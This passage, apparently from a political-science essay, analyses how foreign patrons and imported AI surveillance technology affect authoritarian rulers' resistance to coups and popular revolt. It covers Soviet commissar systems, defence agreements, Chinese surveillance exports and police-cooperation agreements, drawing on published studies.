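Casey traces the difference in coups to how each superpower organised its clients' armies. The Soviet method dates from the Russian civil war, when the Bolsheviks had to hire experienced officers from the Tsar's army. To stop these men from turning on the revolution, the party placed a political commissar beside each commander to countersign his orders. The secret police also placed an agent in the unit, who reported through a separate chain of command. He was officially there to catch foreign spies, but the Soviet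 authorities regarded domestic opponents as agents of foreign enemies, so in practice he watched the officers. The party also recruited heavily among the troops.

This makes a plot very hard to organise, because conspirators need to recruit people in several units without anyone reporting them. Suppose a coup requires ten officers and each has a 10% chance of giving it away. The plot stays secret about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If informers raise each officer's chance of exposing it to 30%, it stays secret less than 3% of the time. Stalin's purges in the late 1930s were an extreme test of the system. In Democracy Paradox, Casey says that 60 percent of officers above brigadier general were executed, and the army never attempted a coup in reply.

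American advisers built armies like their own, which were professional, self-governing and, in theory, out of politics. Such an army leaves politics to civilians in a secure democracy, but in a fragile dictatorship it can become the strongest organisation in the country, and the ruler has little hold over it. In South Vietnam the advisers wanted an effective army to fight the communists, and they complained that Diem gave commands to political cronies and diverted resources to rival forces. Casey thinks Diem understood the danger better than they did. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, and the paramilitary Civil Guard he had built up held them off until loyal troops arrived. He then purged the army further, which angered more officers. After the coup of 1963, South Vietnam's government changed about half a dozen more times in the next couple of years.

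More aid could not have solved Diem's problem, because it would have strengthened the officers he did not control. The American programme deliberately did not provide that control.

Few officers willingly accept commissars and secret police among them, so a ruler who tries to impose them may provoke the coup he fears. Casey sees three ways around this problem. A ruler can survive the officers' reaction by luck, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya in 1975. He tightened his control over the army after each failed plot, until it could not get ammunition without permission from military intelligence. A revolutionary movement can build its own army from the start, or a patron such as the Soviet Union can impose this system from outside.

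Jun Koga Sudduth argues in *Coup risk coup proofing strategy and leader survival* that rulers coup-proof less when a coup is most likely, because strong officers can threaten to strike if the ruler starts to weaken them. Many scholars had assumed the opposite. Sudduth's argument helps explain why the third route matters, since a patron willing to enforce coup-proofing can help a ruler survive the period when he cannot do it alone.

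Such an army may be loyal and still fight badly. In *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, Sudduth describes a general dilemma in which guarding against either coups or rebels can leave a ruler exposed to the other. Moscow faced it too, and Casey notes that Soviet advisers struggled to make the Afghan and Ethiopian armies as effective as they wanted.

### What officers would lose in a coup

Aid can also deter a coup if officers expect to lose the aid by seizing power. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) applies this idea to defence cooperation agreements, which do not commit the partners to fight for each other. A ruler who promises his officers money can later break his word, but he cannot as easily divert fighter aircraft or places at a foreign staff college, and cancelling the agreement would offend the partner. Officers who seize power could lose these benefits,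 because the agreement stays in force only under a recognised government.

The article covers 160 countries from 1980 to 2010. The odds of a coup attempt in a given year were less than half as high in countries with at least one such agreement. For a hypothetical country with no agreement and a 5% risk each year, halving the odds would cut the risk over ten years from 40% to about 23%. Agreements beyond the first eight to ten made no detectable difference. Defence alliances did not reduce the odds of a coup attempt.

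Countries whose armies are already unlikely to attempt coups may simply sign more agreements. The article therefore predicts each country's agreements from the number its neighbours had signed the year before, weighting nearer neighbours more heavily, and the result holds. This method assumes that neighbours' agreements affect coups at home only by encouraging the country to sign its own. That is doubtful, because agreements spread in the 1990s, when whole regions were also becoming more democratic and turning against coups. The article controls for time trends and regional differences, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

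The result seems to clash with Casey's account of American aid and with another finding about training. Across 189 countries between 1970 and 2009, coups became more likely as the United States trained more of a country's officers under its two main programmes. These findings may be compatible because an officer who stages a coup keeps his training and the friends he made on the course, but may lose spare parts, new aircraft and foreign credit. How much he loses depends on the patron. During the Cold War, Casey says, pro-American juntas often replaced other pro-American juntas, and a new ruler who declared himself anti-communist could expect the aid to continue.

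Casey explains the fall in coups after the Cold War along the same lines. Foreign governments began to punish coups with sanctions, which made holding office afterwards worth less. Officers were no less able to seize power than before, and American training had not greatly changed. Sanctions deter officers only if they expect the punishment to last. After Egypt's coup of 2013, Washington froze hundreds of millions of dollars in military aid and held back Apache helicopters and F-16 aircraft, but it lifted most of the freeze in 2015, while the officers who had taken power were still in charge.

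### Promises neither side can guarantee

A ruler gives up autonomy immediately in exchange for help he may need years later, and no court can force the patron to provide it. Glenn Snyder, an American scholar of alliances, described two resulting fears in 1984. A state may fear abandonment, in which its ally deserts it, or entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a conflict it does not want. Reassuring an ally that it won't be abandoned makes the ally bolder, which increases the risk of entrapment for the state that reassured it.

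The weaker partner usually has more to fear from abandonment. When paratroopers attacked his palace in 1960, Diem telephoned the American embassy and did not get the clear support he expected. Fidel Castro had a greater shock two years later, during the Cuban missile crisis. *USSR's Third World Orphans* (Blight and Belkin 1993) draws on letters that Castro released in 1990. On 26 October 1962 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to destroy the United States with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev instead agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade. Castro felt abandoned, thought the pledge worthless and wrote of his people's bitterness. But the United States never invaded, so the bargain served him well.

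Patrons worry that a ruler they protect will take risks he would otherwise avoid. Andrew Boutton examined this problem in a 2019 article, *Coup-Proofing in the Shadow of Intervention*. A ruler who wants to purge his army normally has to fear that the officers will act first. If they think a foreign power would step in to save him, they have more reason to hold back, and he can dismiss rivals and promote loyal relatives. The people he excludes may then take up arms, so protecting him from a coup can increase violence in the country. In another 2019 article, Boutton argues that foreign aid worsens terrorism in personalist regimes, where one man holds most of the power.

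The defence-agreement article offers some evidence against the first step of Boutton's argument, because in its models members of defence alliances were no less likely to suffer a coup attempt. But the article groups all defence alliances together, and Boutton's reasoning applies only where officers believe the ally would intervene against them. A French garrison that had already restored one president would convince officers of this much more than a treaty about foreign invasion.

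A patron could discipline a reckless client by threatening to leave, but the threat is weak if the patron has staked its reputation on him. Casey thinks the instability of American clients drew Washington deeper into their wars, just when it was trying to hand the fighting over to them. Walter Ladwig's *The Forgotten Front* (2017), a study of American support for governments fighting insurgents in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador, found that clients were more likely to reform when Washington attached conditions to its aid than when it gave generously and hoped for cooperation. But conditions work only while the client believes the patron might stop the aid.

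### When Soviet support ended

Around 1990 Moscow cut back the arms and money it gave its clients, began charging them world prices in hard currency, and made clear that it would no longer send troops to save communist governments. This is a better test than most of whether patronage keeps rulers in power, because Moscow withdrew over its own crisis and not because it expected its clients to fall.

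| What happened | Main Soviet clients |
|---|---|
| Protest and negotiation ended communist rule, 1989–90 | Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria |
| Lost an election | Nicaragua (1990) |
| Lost a civil war | Ethiopia (1991), Afghanistan (1992) |
| Merged with a neighbour | South Yemen (1990) |
| Stayed in government after contested elections | Mongolia, Angola, Mozambique, Cambodia |
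| One-party rule survived | Cuba, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea |

Although these 17 regimes had been durable, nine had ended by 1992, none of them in a coup. Among communist states, Romania came closest to a coup when its army turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, but the soldiers were joining a popular uprising, and Ceaușescu had long kept his distance from Moscow.

Officers did attempt coups elsewhere. Ethiopian generals tried to overthrow Mengistu in May 1989 while he was abroad, and Afghanistan's defence minister turned on President Najibullah in March 1990. Both attempts failed. The controls that Moscow had helped to build inside these armies still worked after its support began to shrink, which fits Casey's explanation. But such controls could not win a war. Mengistu executed twelve of his generals in 1990, and rebels took Ethiopia's capital a year later.

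Afghanistan is the clearest evidence that the amount of aid matters too. When Soviet troops left in February 1989, many observers expected Najibullah to fall within months. He held on for three years with Soviet weapons, fuel and money, some of which he used to pay militias to stay on his side. Moscow and Washington agreed to end arms deliveries to both sides from January 1992. The most important militia commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, then changed sides, and the government collapsed in April. Casey's finding that the patron's methods matter more than its generosity therefore applies best to coups, because a client at war also needs the supplies.

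In eastern Europe, the threat of Soviet intervention had mattered more than either. Moscow had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and once people no longer expected it to intervene, the governments had little means of resisting mass protest. Most of the regimes that survived without Moscow had fought their own way to power, including those of Cuba, Vietnam, Angola and Mozambique. This supports the view that revolutionary origins explain part of the Soviet clients' durability. But the pattern has exceptions, since a Soviet occupation had installed North Korea's government and a Vietnamese invasion had installed Cambodia's.

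The test cannot separate the effect of losing protection from the effects of other changes at the time. Cuba lost its subsidised trade along with its Soviet patron, and its economy shrank by about a third. Communist ideology also lost much of its appeal. American clients suffered too as the superpowers' rivalry faded. Blight and Belkin note that Washington had recently suspended military aid to Pakistan and stood by while rebels and soldiers overthrew the presidents of Liberia and Somalia.

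Blight and Belkin feared that the clients Moscow had abandoned would become desperate. They argued that a leader who expects to be destroyed whatever he does may rationally choose to fight, and that threats of destruction cannot deter him. They linked Iraq's invasion of Kuwait partly to Saddam Hussein's alarm at the Soviet retreat, and were especially worried about Cuba and North Korea.

Most of the abandoned rulers instead looked for new partners or made peace with old enemies. Syria joined the American-led coalition against Iraq even though, according to unconfirmed reports, it needed up to 50,000 troops to suppress protests at home. Vietnam repaired its relations with China in 1991 and with the United States in 1995. Cuba legalised the dollar in 1993 and opened to foreign tourists. North Korea, however, turned to a more dangerous form of protection and tested its first nuclear weapon in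 2006.

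## What AI surveillance does for insecure rulers, and which governments buy it

Moscow watched its clients' armies through commissars and secret police agents, which required loyal people in every unit. Surveillance AI is software, such as facial recognition, that identifies and tracks people in large volumes of data. A ruler can buy it from a company, and it could give him some of the same information with fewer people. Much of the evidence about its effects comes from China, which uses it heavily at home and sells it abroad.

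### From a camera to an arrest

Suppose several thousand people march through a capital to demand that the president resign. Without surveillance software, the police have footage of the crowd and a few names from informers. They can break up the march, but they cannot tell the twenty organisers from the thousands who joined.

A government has to collect records before software can help. Cameras film the streets, and phone companies log which phones were nearby. Equipment inside the network can inspect internet traffic and block some of it. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), report that researchers have found such equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 72 countries. It has been used to censor the internet in at least 18 of them.

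Facial-recognition software then turns each filmed face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from identity photographs. A close enough match gives the police a name. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China, cites a 2018 police contract for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

A name is more useful when the police can link it to other records, such as an address, phone or bank account. In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE helped Nicolás Maduro's government create a "fatherland card". According to Carter and Carter, the card's records cover voting, party membership, social media use, personal finances and medical histories.

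Software can also look for people whose records resemble those of known troublemakers. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on residents' movements and contacts and flags people for investigation. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare it with Sfera, a facial-recognition system in Moscow, and with systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. They argue that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, and that prediction lets a government act against opponents before they mobilise.

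The president can now arrest the twenty organisers at home, which is less likely to anger bystanders than shooting protesters at a march. He can also use the records to decide who receives a job or a food parcel. Maduro's government appears to have used the fatherland card to steer state resources to its supporters.

### Fewer people to trust

East Germany shows how many people surveillance used to take. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. The state had to recruit and manage all of them, and any of them could warn a target or stop reporting.

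Software can reduce the number of officers needed to watch surveillance cameras. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras, where one officer can watch 20 screens, the police would need 50 officers at a time, or about 250 to cover every shift. If software alerts an officer only when it finds a match, five at a time may be enough, or 25 in all. A ruler can probably find 25 people he trusts among his relatives and old comrades, but finding 250 would be harder.

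With AI surveillance, a ruler can stay in power with a smaller winning coalition, in the terms of selectorate theory, so he has fewer people to reward. He still needs police to make the arrests and soldiers in case the arrests fail. Each remaining surveillance operator also matters more, because a few people control what the ruler sees.

Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and that more of the new recruits went into skilled desk jobs.

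### Crowds and officers

Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, name revolt from below and a coup from within as the two main dangers to authoritarian regimes. Facial recognition helps more against revolt, because the police do not know who is in the crowd. It helps less against a coup, because the ruler already knows his colonels' faces, and footage of two of them together doesn't show whether they are planning an exercise or a coup.

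Monitoring phones is more useful against officers. Location records could show that commanders of separate units have started meeting at night. In the earlier example of a ten-officer plot, raising each officer's chance of exposing it from 10% to 15% would cut the chance that it stays secret from about 35% to about 20%.

Plotters can leave their phones at home, though. Software that predicts behaviour also needs many past examples, and even a country with frequent coups has had only a few dozen plots. The worst problem is that the security service running the system may join the plot. A ruler could give rival agencies their own systems, much as Moscow kept separate reporting channels, but then he would again need more loyal people.

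Popular pressure has become a larger part of the danger to rulers. In a discussion of sub-Saharan Africa, Carter and Carter report that coups and assassinations caused 70% of autocrats' exits from office between 1960 and 1989 but only 25% between 1990 and 2021. The share due to elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure rose from 25% to 68%.

Whether surveillance is worth an alignment depends on the kind of danger a ruler faces at home. The hypothetical ruler in the earlier model faced a 15% yearly domestic risk. Suppose nine points of this come from revolt and six from a coup, and a strong power's surveillance system halves the risk of revolt but does nothing about coups. His domestic risk falls to 10.5%. If aligning with the power raises his foreign risk to 5%, as before, his chance of lasting the year is 85.0%, against 83.3% if he resists. But if three points come from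 revolt and twelve from a coup, his domestic risk falls only to 13.5%. Aligning then gives him an 82.2% chance of lasting the year, so he should resist.

### What surveillance did in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these by place and date with 28,023 contracts that security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms.

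Purchases increased slightly just before an episode of unrest and much more in the quarter after it. A local economic shock might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather, and they got a similar result.

It is harder to find out whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists used the weather again, because some weather makes unrest more likely and police cannot control it. The same weather led to less unrest in places where security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by non-security bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect more modern cities being calmer.

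This is good evidence that police technology reduced local unrest, but the effect may not come from the software alone, since places that had experienced unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras. News reports may also miss unrest that the authorities suppress, although the economists argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local protests. The economists do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

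The contracts also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products. Such firms were about three times as likely to start exporting. Chinese police demand has therefore helped create the products that foreign rulers can buy.

Xu Xu, a political scientist, studied an older form of digital surveillance in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). He reasoned that a ruler has to win over the whole population with public services when he cannot identify his opponents, so surveillance that identifies them lets him arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times. After adopting it, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public services.

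Xu's finding suggests that surveillance may reduce the number of police a government has to recruit but not its security budget, because equipment costs money too. The finding also suggests that a patron's surveillance technology can partly replace its cash. Egypt needed foreign money and food partly to avoid angering its population, and a government that can find protest leaders early may need less of both.

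### What happened in countries that bought it

Carter and Carter examined 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries that had received no Huawei project to estimate what would have happened in each recipient without one. In autocracies, they found increases in digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, internet filtering and the punishment of people for what they wrote online. They found no such effects in democracies.

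Costa Rica, a democracy, was the fourth-largest recipient. Its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, and he closed the unit. The Ugandan government faced no comparable check. It ignored privacy laws and later passed laws that gave it more freedom to monitor people.

These estimates cover much more than AI, since communications projects made up about 90% of the value and many of them supplied ordinary networks. The method also cannot fully rule out that governments already planning a crackdown bought the equipment for that purpose. Many contracts are secret, which probably makes the technology's effect look smaller, because some countries in the comparison group may have received Chinese technology too.

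More repression does not prove that a ruler became safer. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda bought a $126 million facial-recognition system from Huawei and won the 2021 election, but he had already held power since 1986, before he had the system.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues had to build their own record of the international trade for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. The April 2025 version starts with the bibliography of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Only 313 of its 1,300 items described actual AI deals. The economists then searched the websites of every company in the report and news about them, and found 15,351 more sources, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. Finally, they searched for exports by firms on a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies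 from Capital IQ, a financial database.

Software extracted the buyer, seller and year from each source, and a person checked the results. In a test on Google, the procedure wrongly rejected two of 206 sources. The record contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Among the 100 largest economies, which the economists used for their main tests, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

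The record has gaps because it relies on public announcements. American firms may be less willing to advertise sales to dictators, but comparisons that leave out the United States give very similar results. Most announcements omit the price, so the economists know the value of only about 5% of the deals, and counting deals gives a single site the same weight as a national camera network. Some buyers were private companies, which may not have been working for the state.

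The economists divided countries by their score on Polity, an index of political institutions, and grouped autocracies with weak democracies. They found that this group was more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, relative to its imports of other advanced technologies such as robots. This qualification matters, since the average mature democracy made 18.2 purchases over the period and the average country in the other group made 8.5, largely because mature democracies tend to be richer.

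After adjusting for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were almost as likely as mature democracies to import surveillance AI from a given country, with a gap of only about half a percentage point. They were 3.8 points less likely to import other advanced technology.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. American sales showed no such difference. Three of the 23 American firms in the record had restricted sales, but the first did so in 2018, and China's pattern looks similar, though weaker, before then.

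China still supplied 51% of Africa's surveillance technology imports in 2023, while the European Union supplied 22% and the United States at most 5%, according to China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*.

### Do protests lead governments to buy?

Beraja and colleagues then studied when autocracies and weak democracies bought AI surveillance technology from China. They measured unrest by counting about 18 million reported events worldwide and compared each country with itself over time.

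The table shows the percentage-point change in a country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI when unrest is one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly large increase in unrest. Changes are relative to the year before the unrest. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Timing of the purchase | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the unrest | −2.5 | −6.6 to 1.6 |
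| Same year as the unrest | 7.3 | −0.7 to 15.3 |
| One year after | −2.4 | −4.9 to 0.1 |
| Two years after | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.2 |

Purchases rose only in the year of the unrest. The first estimate, 7.3 points, is not quite significant at the 5% level. When the economists allow each country its own long-term trend, the estimate rises to 9.4 points and is barely significant.

Several comparisons support the idea that rulers were buying a means of control. Unrest did not lead mature democracies to buy more Chinese surveillance AI, nor did it lead autocracies to buy more American surveillance AI or more of other advanced Chinese products. Autocracies' purchases of Chinese weapons followed a pattern similar to their purchases of surveillance AI, but Chinese construction and infrastructure investment did not.

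The economists say the lack of an earlier trend suggests that unrest causes purchases. This makes it less likely that purchases were already rising when unrest happened to occur. But the test looks back only two years. The data are also annual, so they can't show whether a contract came before or after a riot in the same year. Some large projects take months to negotiate, and a protest may only have hurried a deal that was already close.

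A crackdown could also cause both the protests and the AI purchases. If a president bans the opposition, protests may follow, and he may buy cameras as part of the same plan. Similarly, the economists find that autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI in years of high unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. They interpret both the purchases and the decline as results of a move toward tighter control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline.

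The measure of unrest is also broad. It includes reports of demands, disapproval and foreign sanctions as well as protests and violence, so part of the increase may reflect diplomatic trouble. Sanctions could also push a government toward China by cutting it off from other suppliers.

The study comes closest to measuring survival when it compares 44 autocracies and weak democracies. Of the 21 that bought more Chinese AI than the median during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The difference could easily be chance, because if the six transitions had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time. The comparison is also between regimes, not individual leaders.

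### Unrest or partnership with China

Greitens (2025) reported a different result in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, her testimony to a US congressional commission. In a working paper, she and Edward Goldring found that the strongest predictor of which countries received Chinese surveillance technology was whether they had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. China uses the term for relationships of differing closeness, most of which carry no promise of defence.

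Greitens and Goldring use partnerships to explain which countries receive the technology, but a partnership that lasts for years cannot explain why purchases increase in one particular year. Beraja and colleagues explain when a given country buys it by looking at unrest, which cannot easily explain why one troubled government buys from China and another doesn't.

A ruler threatened by protests might seek a partnership with China and buy surveillance cameras as part of the same effort to stay in power, as omnibalancing would predict. Researchers using a statistical model could then attribute the purchase to the partnership when the protests led to both. Alternatively, China may offer partnerships and cameras to countries it values for their ports or minerals, regardless of how secure their rulers are. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether unrest tends to come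 before a new or closer partnership.

A US indictment alleges that Huawei installed surveillance equipment in Iran that the authorities used to identify and detain protesters in 2009, before Iran and China formed their comprehensive strategic partnership in 2016. One case cannot settle whether the technology or the partnership usually comes first, and Iran had close commercial ties with China long before 2016.

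Beraja and colleagues tested another kind of tie, Chinese aid. Countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy surveillance AI, and the difference between regime types remained. Carter and Carter, however, found that Huawei projects went more often to recipients of Chinese aid and to populous and poorer countries. The projects went no more often to autocracies or to countries that had a coup attempt the year before. Customers for a phone network probably differ from customers for facial recognition, but the result on coups fits the view that rulers do not see this technology mainly as protection from their officers.

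Crime is another motive. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries with high crime were comparatively likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology, as were countries of strategic importance to China. In her 2025 testimony, she said that some governments want safer streets and find Chinese help quick and affordable. A purchase after riots may therefore have had little to do with the ruler's fear of losing office.

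Partnership with China seems to predict which governments buy its surveillance technology better than unrest does, though unrest adds some information about when they buy. Evidence that frightened rulers change sides to get the technology would be stronger support for David's theory. Rulers can also buy other surveillance tools without turning to China. An article in War on the Rocks cites a 2016 report by Privacy International, a British campaign group, that identified 528 companies in the surveillance industry. Over 87% of them were in member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

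### How surveillance can make a ruler less safe

Some scholars think AI adds to a ruler's insecurity, partly because of false alarms. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government, and a system catches 90% of the organisers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged are organisers. The government makes new enemies if it arrests them all, and checking them all requires the large police force that the software was supposed to replace.

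A ruler may also learn less than he thinks. People who know the state is watching hide their opinions, so caution can look like loyalty in the data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can strengthen an autocrat's mistaken beliefs, because its data come from a society that is afraid to correct him. Karpa and colleagues describe an older version of the problem. A government that censors too much comes to depend for information on regional officials and security services, who can use this dependence for their own ends. AI could help a ruler check their reports, but only if they do not control the data.

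Museveni also depends on technicians. In 2018 the Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become a leading opponent of Museveni. According to Carter and Carter, the police enlisted Huawei engineers to help operate it, read his encrypted messages and track his location. Engineers gave similar help against journalists in Zambia. Huawei has denied such involvement. If the account is right, the police relied on a foreign company's employees for intelligence on Museveni's main rival, and those employees could have withheld it or passed it to others.

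Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues more broadly that AI is becoming a source of power that no legal system can control, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies. He expects governments to lose control of their basic work as they build AI into it. His evidence is mostly legal reasoning and examples from finance and government contracting, and he does not identify a ruler whom AI has weakened. The argument is more relevant to systems that act on their own than to software that matches faces for the police.

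The practical failures are better documented. Carter and Carter cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found that several governments struggled to use the digital repression tools they had imported. Huawei advertised a steep fall in crime in Nairobi after it installed cameras there. But Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2019 that police had recorded a smaller fall at first, and more crime by 2017 than before the cameras.

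Surveillance has also failed in national crises. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, visited the Chinese camera maker Hikvision in 2019 and urged his officials to catch up with what he had seen. In January 2022 a protest over fuel prices spread to Almaty, the largest city, where crowds stormed the city hall and the airport despite an extensive camera network. Tokayev asked Russia and its allies for troops. He also dismissed his domestic intelligence chief, Karim Massimov, whom the government accused of taking part in a plot and a court later convicted of treason.

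Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, had bought equipment to intercept phone and internet traffic. When student protests grew in July 2024, her government shut down the internet, which also cut off much of what the equipment could monitor. She fled to India on 5 August, after the army refused to enforce a curfew by shooting civilians. Better facial recognition would have helped her government identify more protesters, but it could not have made the army enforce the curfew.

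These failures are easier to find than successes, because if surveillance stops a protest movement at its first meeting, there may be no crisis to study.

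## How rulers obtain protection from China, the United States and Russia today

Sheikh Hasina could buy equipment to intercept phone calls, but no foreign government sent soldiers when her own army refused to shoot. The help a ruler can get today depends on which foreign power provides it. China mostly helps the ruler's police. The United States mostly strengthens the armed forces against other countries, and has recently begun to provide computing power for AI. Russia sends guards and soldiers, mainly to military governments in Africa.

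### China's help for the police

In April 2022 Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles for security cooperation. In *A New World Cop on the Beat*, Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) describe the diplomacy around it as promoting a vision that closely links the security of regimes with the security of the world.

The initiative applies abroad an idea that Xi first used at home. Greitens explains that Xi's concept of national security centres on the Communist Party's rule and his own leadership of it, with foreign policy in a supporting role. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese officials see the main threats to stability as internal, including separatism, terrorism and "colour revolutions", their term for popular uprisings they blame on the West. China therefore relies mainly on police agencies abroad, whereas the United States relies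 on its armed forces. Using police also helps Beijing deflect accusations of military expansion.

Police training is the most widespread form of this help. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz counted 900 programmes in at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025, according to the Strauss Center (2025) at the University of Texas at Austin. In September 2024 Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, promised to train 3,000 more foreign officers within a year.

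Many courses are too short or too ordinary to make much difference to a ruler. Greitens mentions a two-week class on railway safety for about ten Russian police officers, and another on disaster relief for 14 Iranian officials.

Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, found at least 205 such agreements from 2006 to 2025, involving 74 countries and Taiwan. Chinese sources claimed more than 400 in 2023, so the public record is incomplete. The table covers the 170 bilateral agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security signed. Many of these cover several subjects.

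| Subject | Agreements that mention it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transnational crime | 69 | 41% |
| Drugs | 61 | 36% |
| Terrorism, separatism and extremism | 57 | 34% |
| Building up the partner's police | 52 | 31% |
| Immigration and borders | 51 | 30% |
| Protecting Chinese people and property abroad | 31 | 18% |

Most of this is normal police business. The United States is among the ministry's five most frequent partners, and the US attorney general signed five memorandums in 2006 alone. But while building up the police in Europe often means joint patrols with Chinese officers, elsewhere it can include equipment, training and operational support. A government can also use an agreement on separatism or extremism against peaceful opponents.

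When Xi visited Hanoi in December 2023, China and Vietnam agreed to cooperate on "regime security and institutional security", according to their joint statement, quoted in NTU Singapore's *China-Vietnam deal points to common security worries about Western forces* (2023). CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that they promised to exchange intelligence and to guard against colour revolutions and "peaceful evolution", a communist term for gradual political change that the West encourages. They also agreed to work together against breaches of their laws on religion and foreign charities. Few governments have stated so openly that they want a foreign partner's help against domestic opposition.

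Vietnam also moved closer to China's position on Taiwan in the same statement. In 2022 it had supported the peaceful development of relations between the two sides of the Taiwan Strait. In 2023 it dropped that phrase and recognised Taiwan as an inalienable part of China's territory, and Taiwan's foreign ministry protested. Vietnam may have changed the wording in return for Chinese help, but the statement also covered trade and many other matters, so the connection is uncertain.

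Greitens describes several other benefits for China. Its officials can better protect Chinese companies and citizens abroad, and can watch or pursue Chinese dissidents there. They learn what the partner's leaders fear. They also gain influence inside ministries, and Beijing could later use that influence to pressure the government. This influence should worry a ruler most, since he is letting a foreign power into the service that protects him.

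### How deep the Chinese ties go

Most of these relationships have no alliance treaty, so they don't appear in alliance data. In *Security ties between autocracies*, Mokry (2026) instead proposes the concept of security ties, defined as sustained security-related interactions that serve a regime's survival. They include high-level meetings, support for regime security, military training and arms, joint operations short of combat, and help in wartime. For each kind, she measures how intense the cooperation is and at what level it takes place (depth), and the share of years in which it occurred (durability). She also records which officials take part.

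Mokry credits David with the underlying logic. He wrote about weak states, but she thinks the vulnerability of the regime matters instead, and even a capable state can have a vulnerable regime. She also thinks rulers anticipate insecurity, so a government with no rebels may still want foreign help with policing in case it faces some later.

This makes the theory more useful for today's autocracies, but also harder to refute, because almost any autocrat can be said to anticipate trouble. Her definition has the same problem. If security ties serve regime survival by definition, finding many of them cannot show that rulers sought them in order to stay in power. Nigeria, for example, buys Chinese weapons while fighting a jihadist insurgency, but a government with no fear of losing power would also buy weapons to fight one.

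A study of China's ties with ten autocracies between 2019 and 2024, chosen to represent 107, found that only Russia, Iran and Vietnam had deep cooperation with China on regime security. China's contacts with Russia were by far the deepest overall, and after 2022 they crowded out its contacts with other autocracies. North Korea, China's only treaty ally, had hardly any recorded contacts with China, though its secrecy may explain part of that.

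China's cooperation with Vietnam on regime security looks durable if the regular meetings between their police ministries count as protection for the regime, but not if they count as ordinary policing. Mokry recorded only one-off cooperation on regime security and therefore rates it as deep but not durable. Zhuang and colleagues report that the two ministries meet every year to discuss crime and sign minutes each time. Each set of minutes counts as an agreement, which helps make Vietnam the Chinese ministry's most frequent partner.

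China does much more for Russia than for any other country in the sample. In 2023 it supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics and nearly 70 percent of its imported machine tools, which helped Russia keep fighting in Ukraine. Smaller partners have little reason to expect the same support, because Russia is a nuclear power whose defeat would damage China's position.

### American help at sea, Chinese help at home

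Vietnam has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea and gets help there from the United States. In September 2023, three months before Xi's visit, President Biden went to Hanoi and the two governments announced a comprehensive strategic partnership. Kardon (2025), in *Vietnam Wants U.S. Help at Sea and Chinese Help at Home*, explains that Washington saw defence cooperation with Vietnam as a way to counter Chinese activity at sea.

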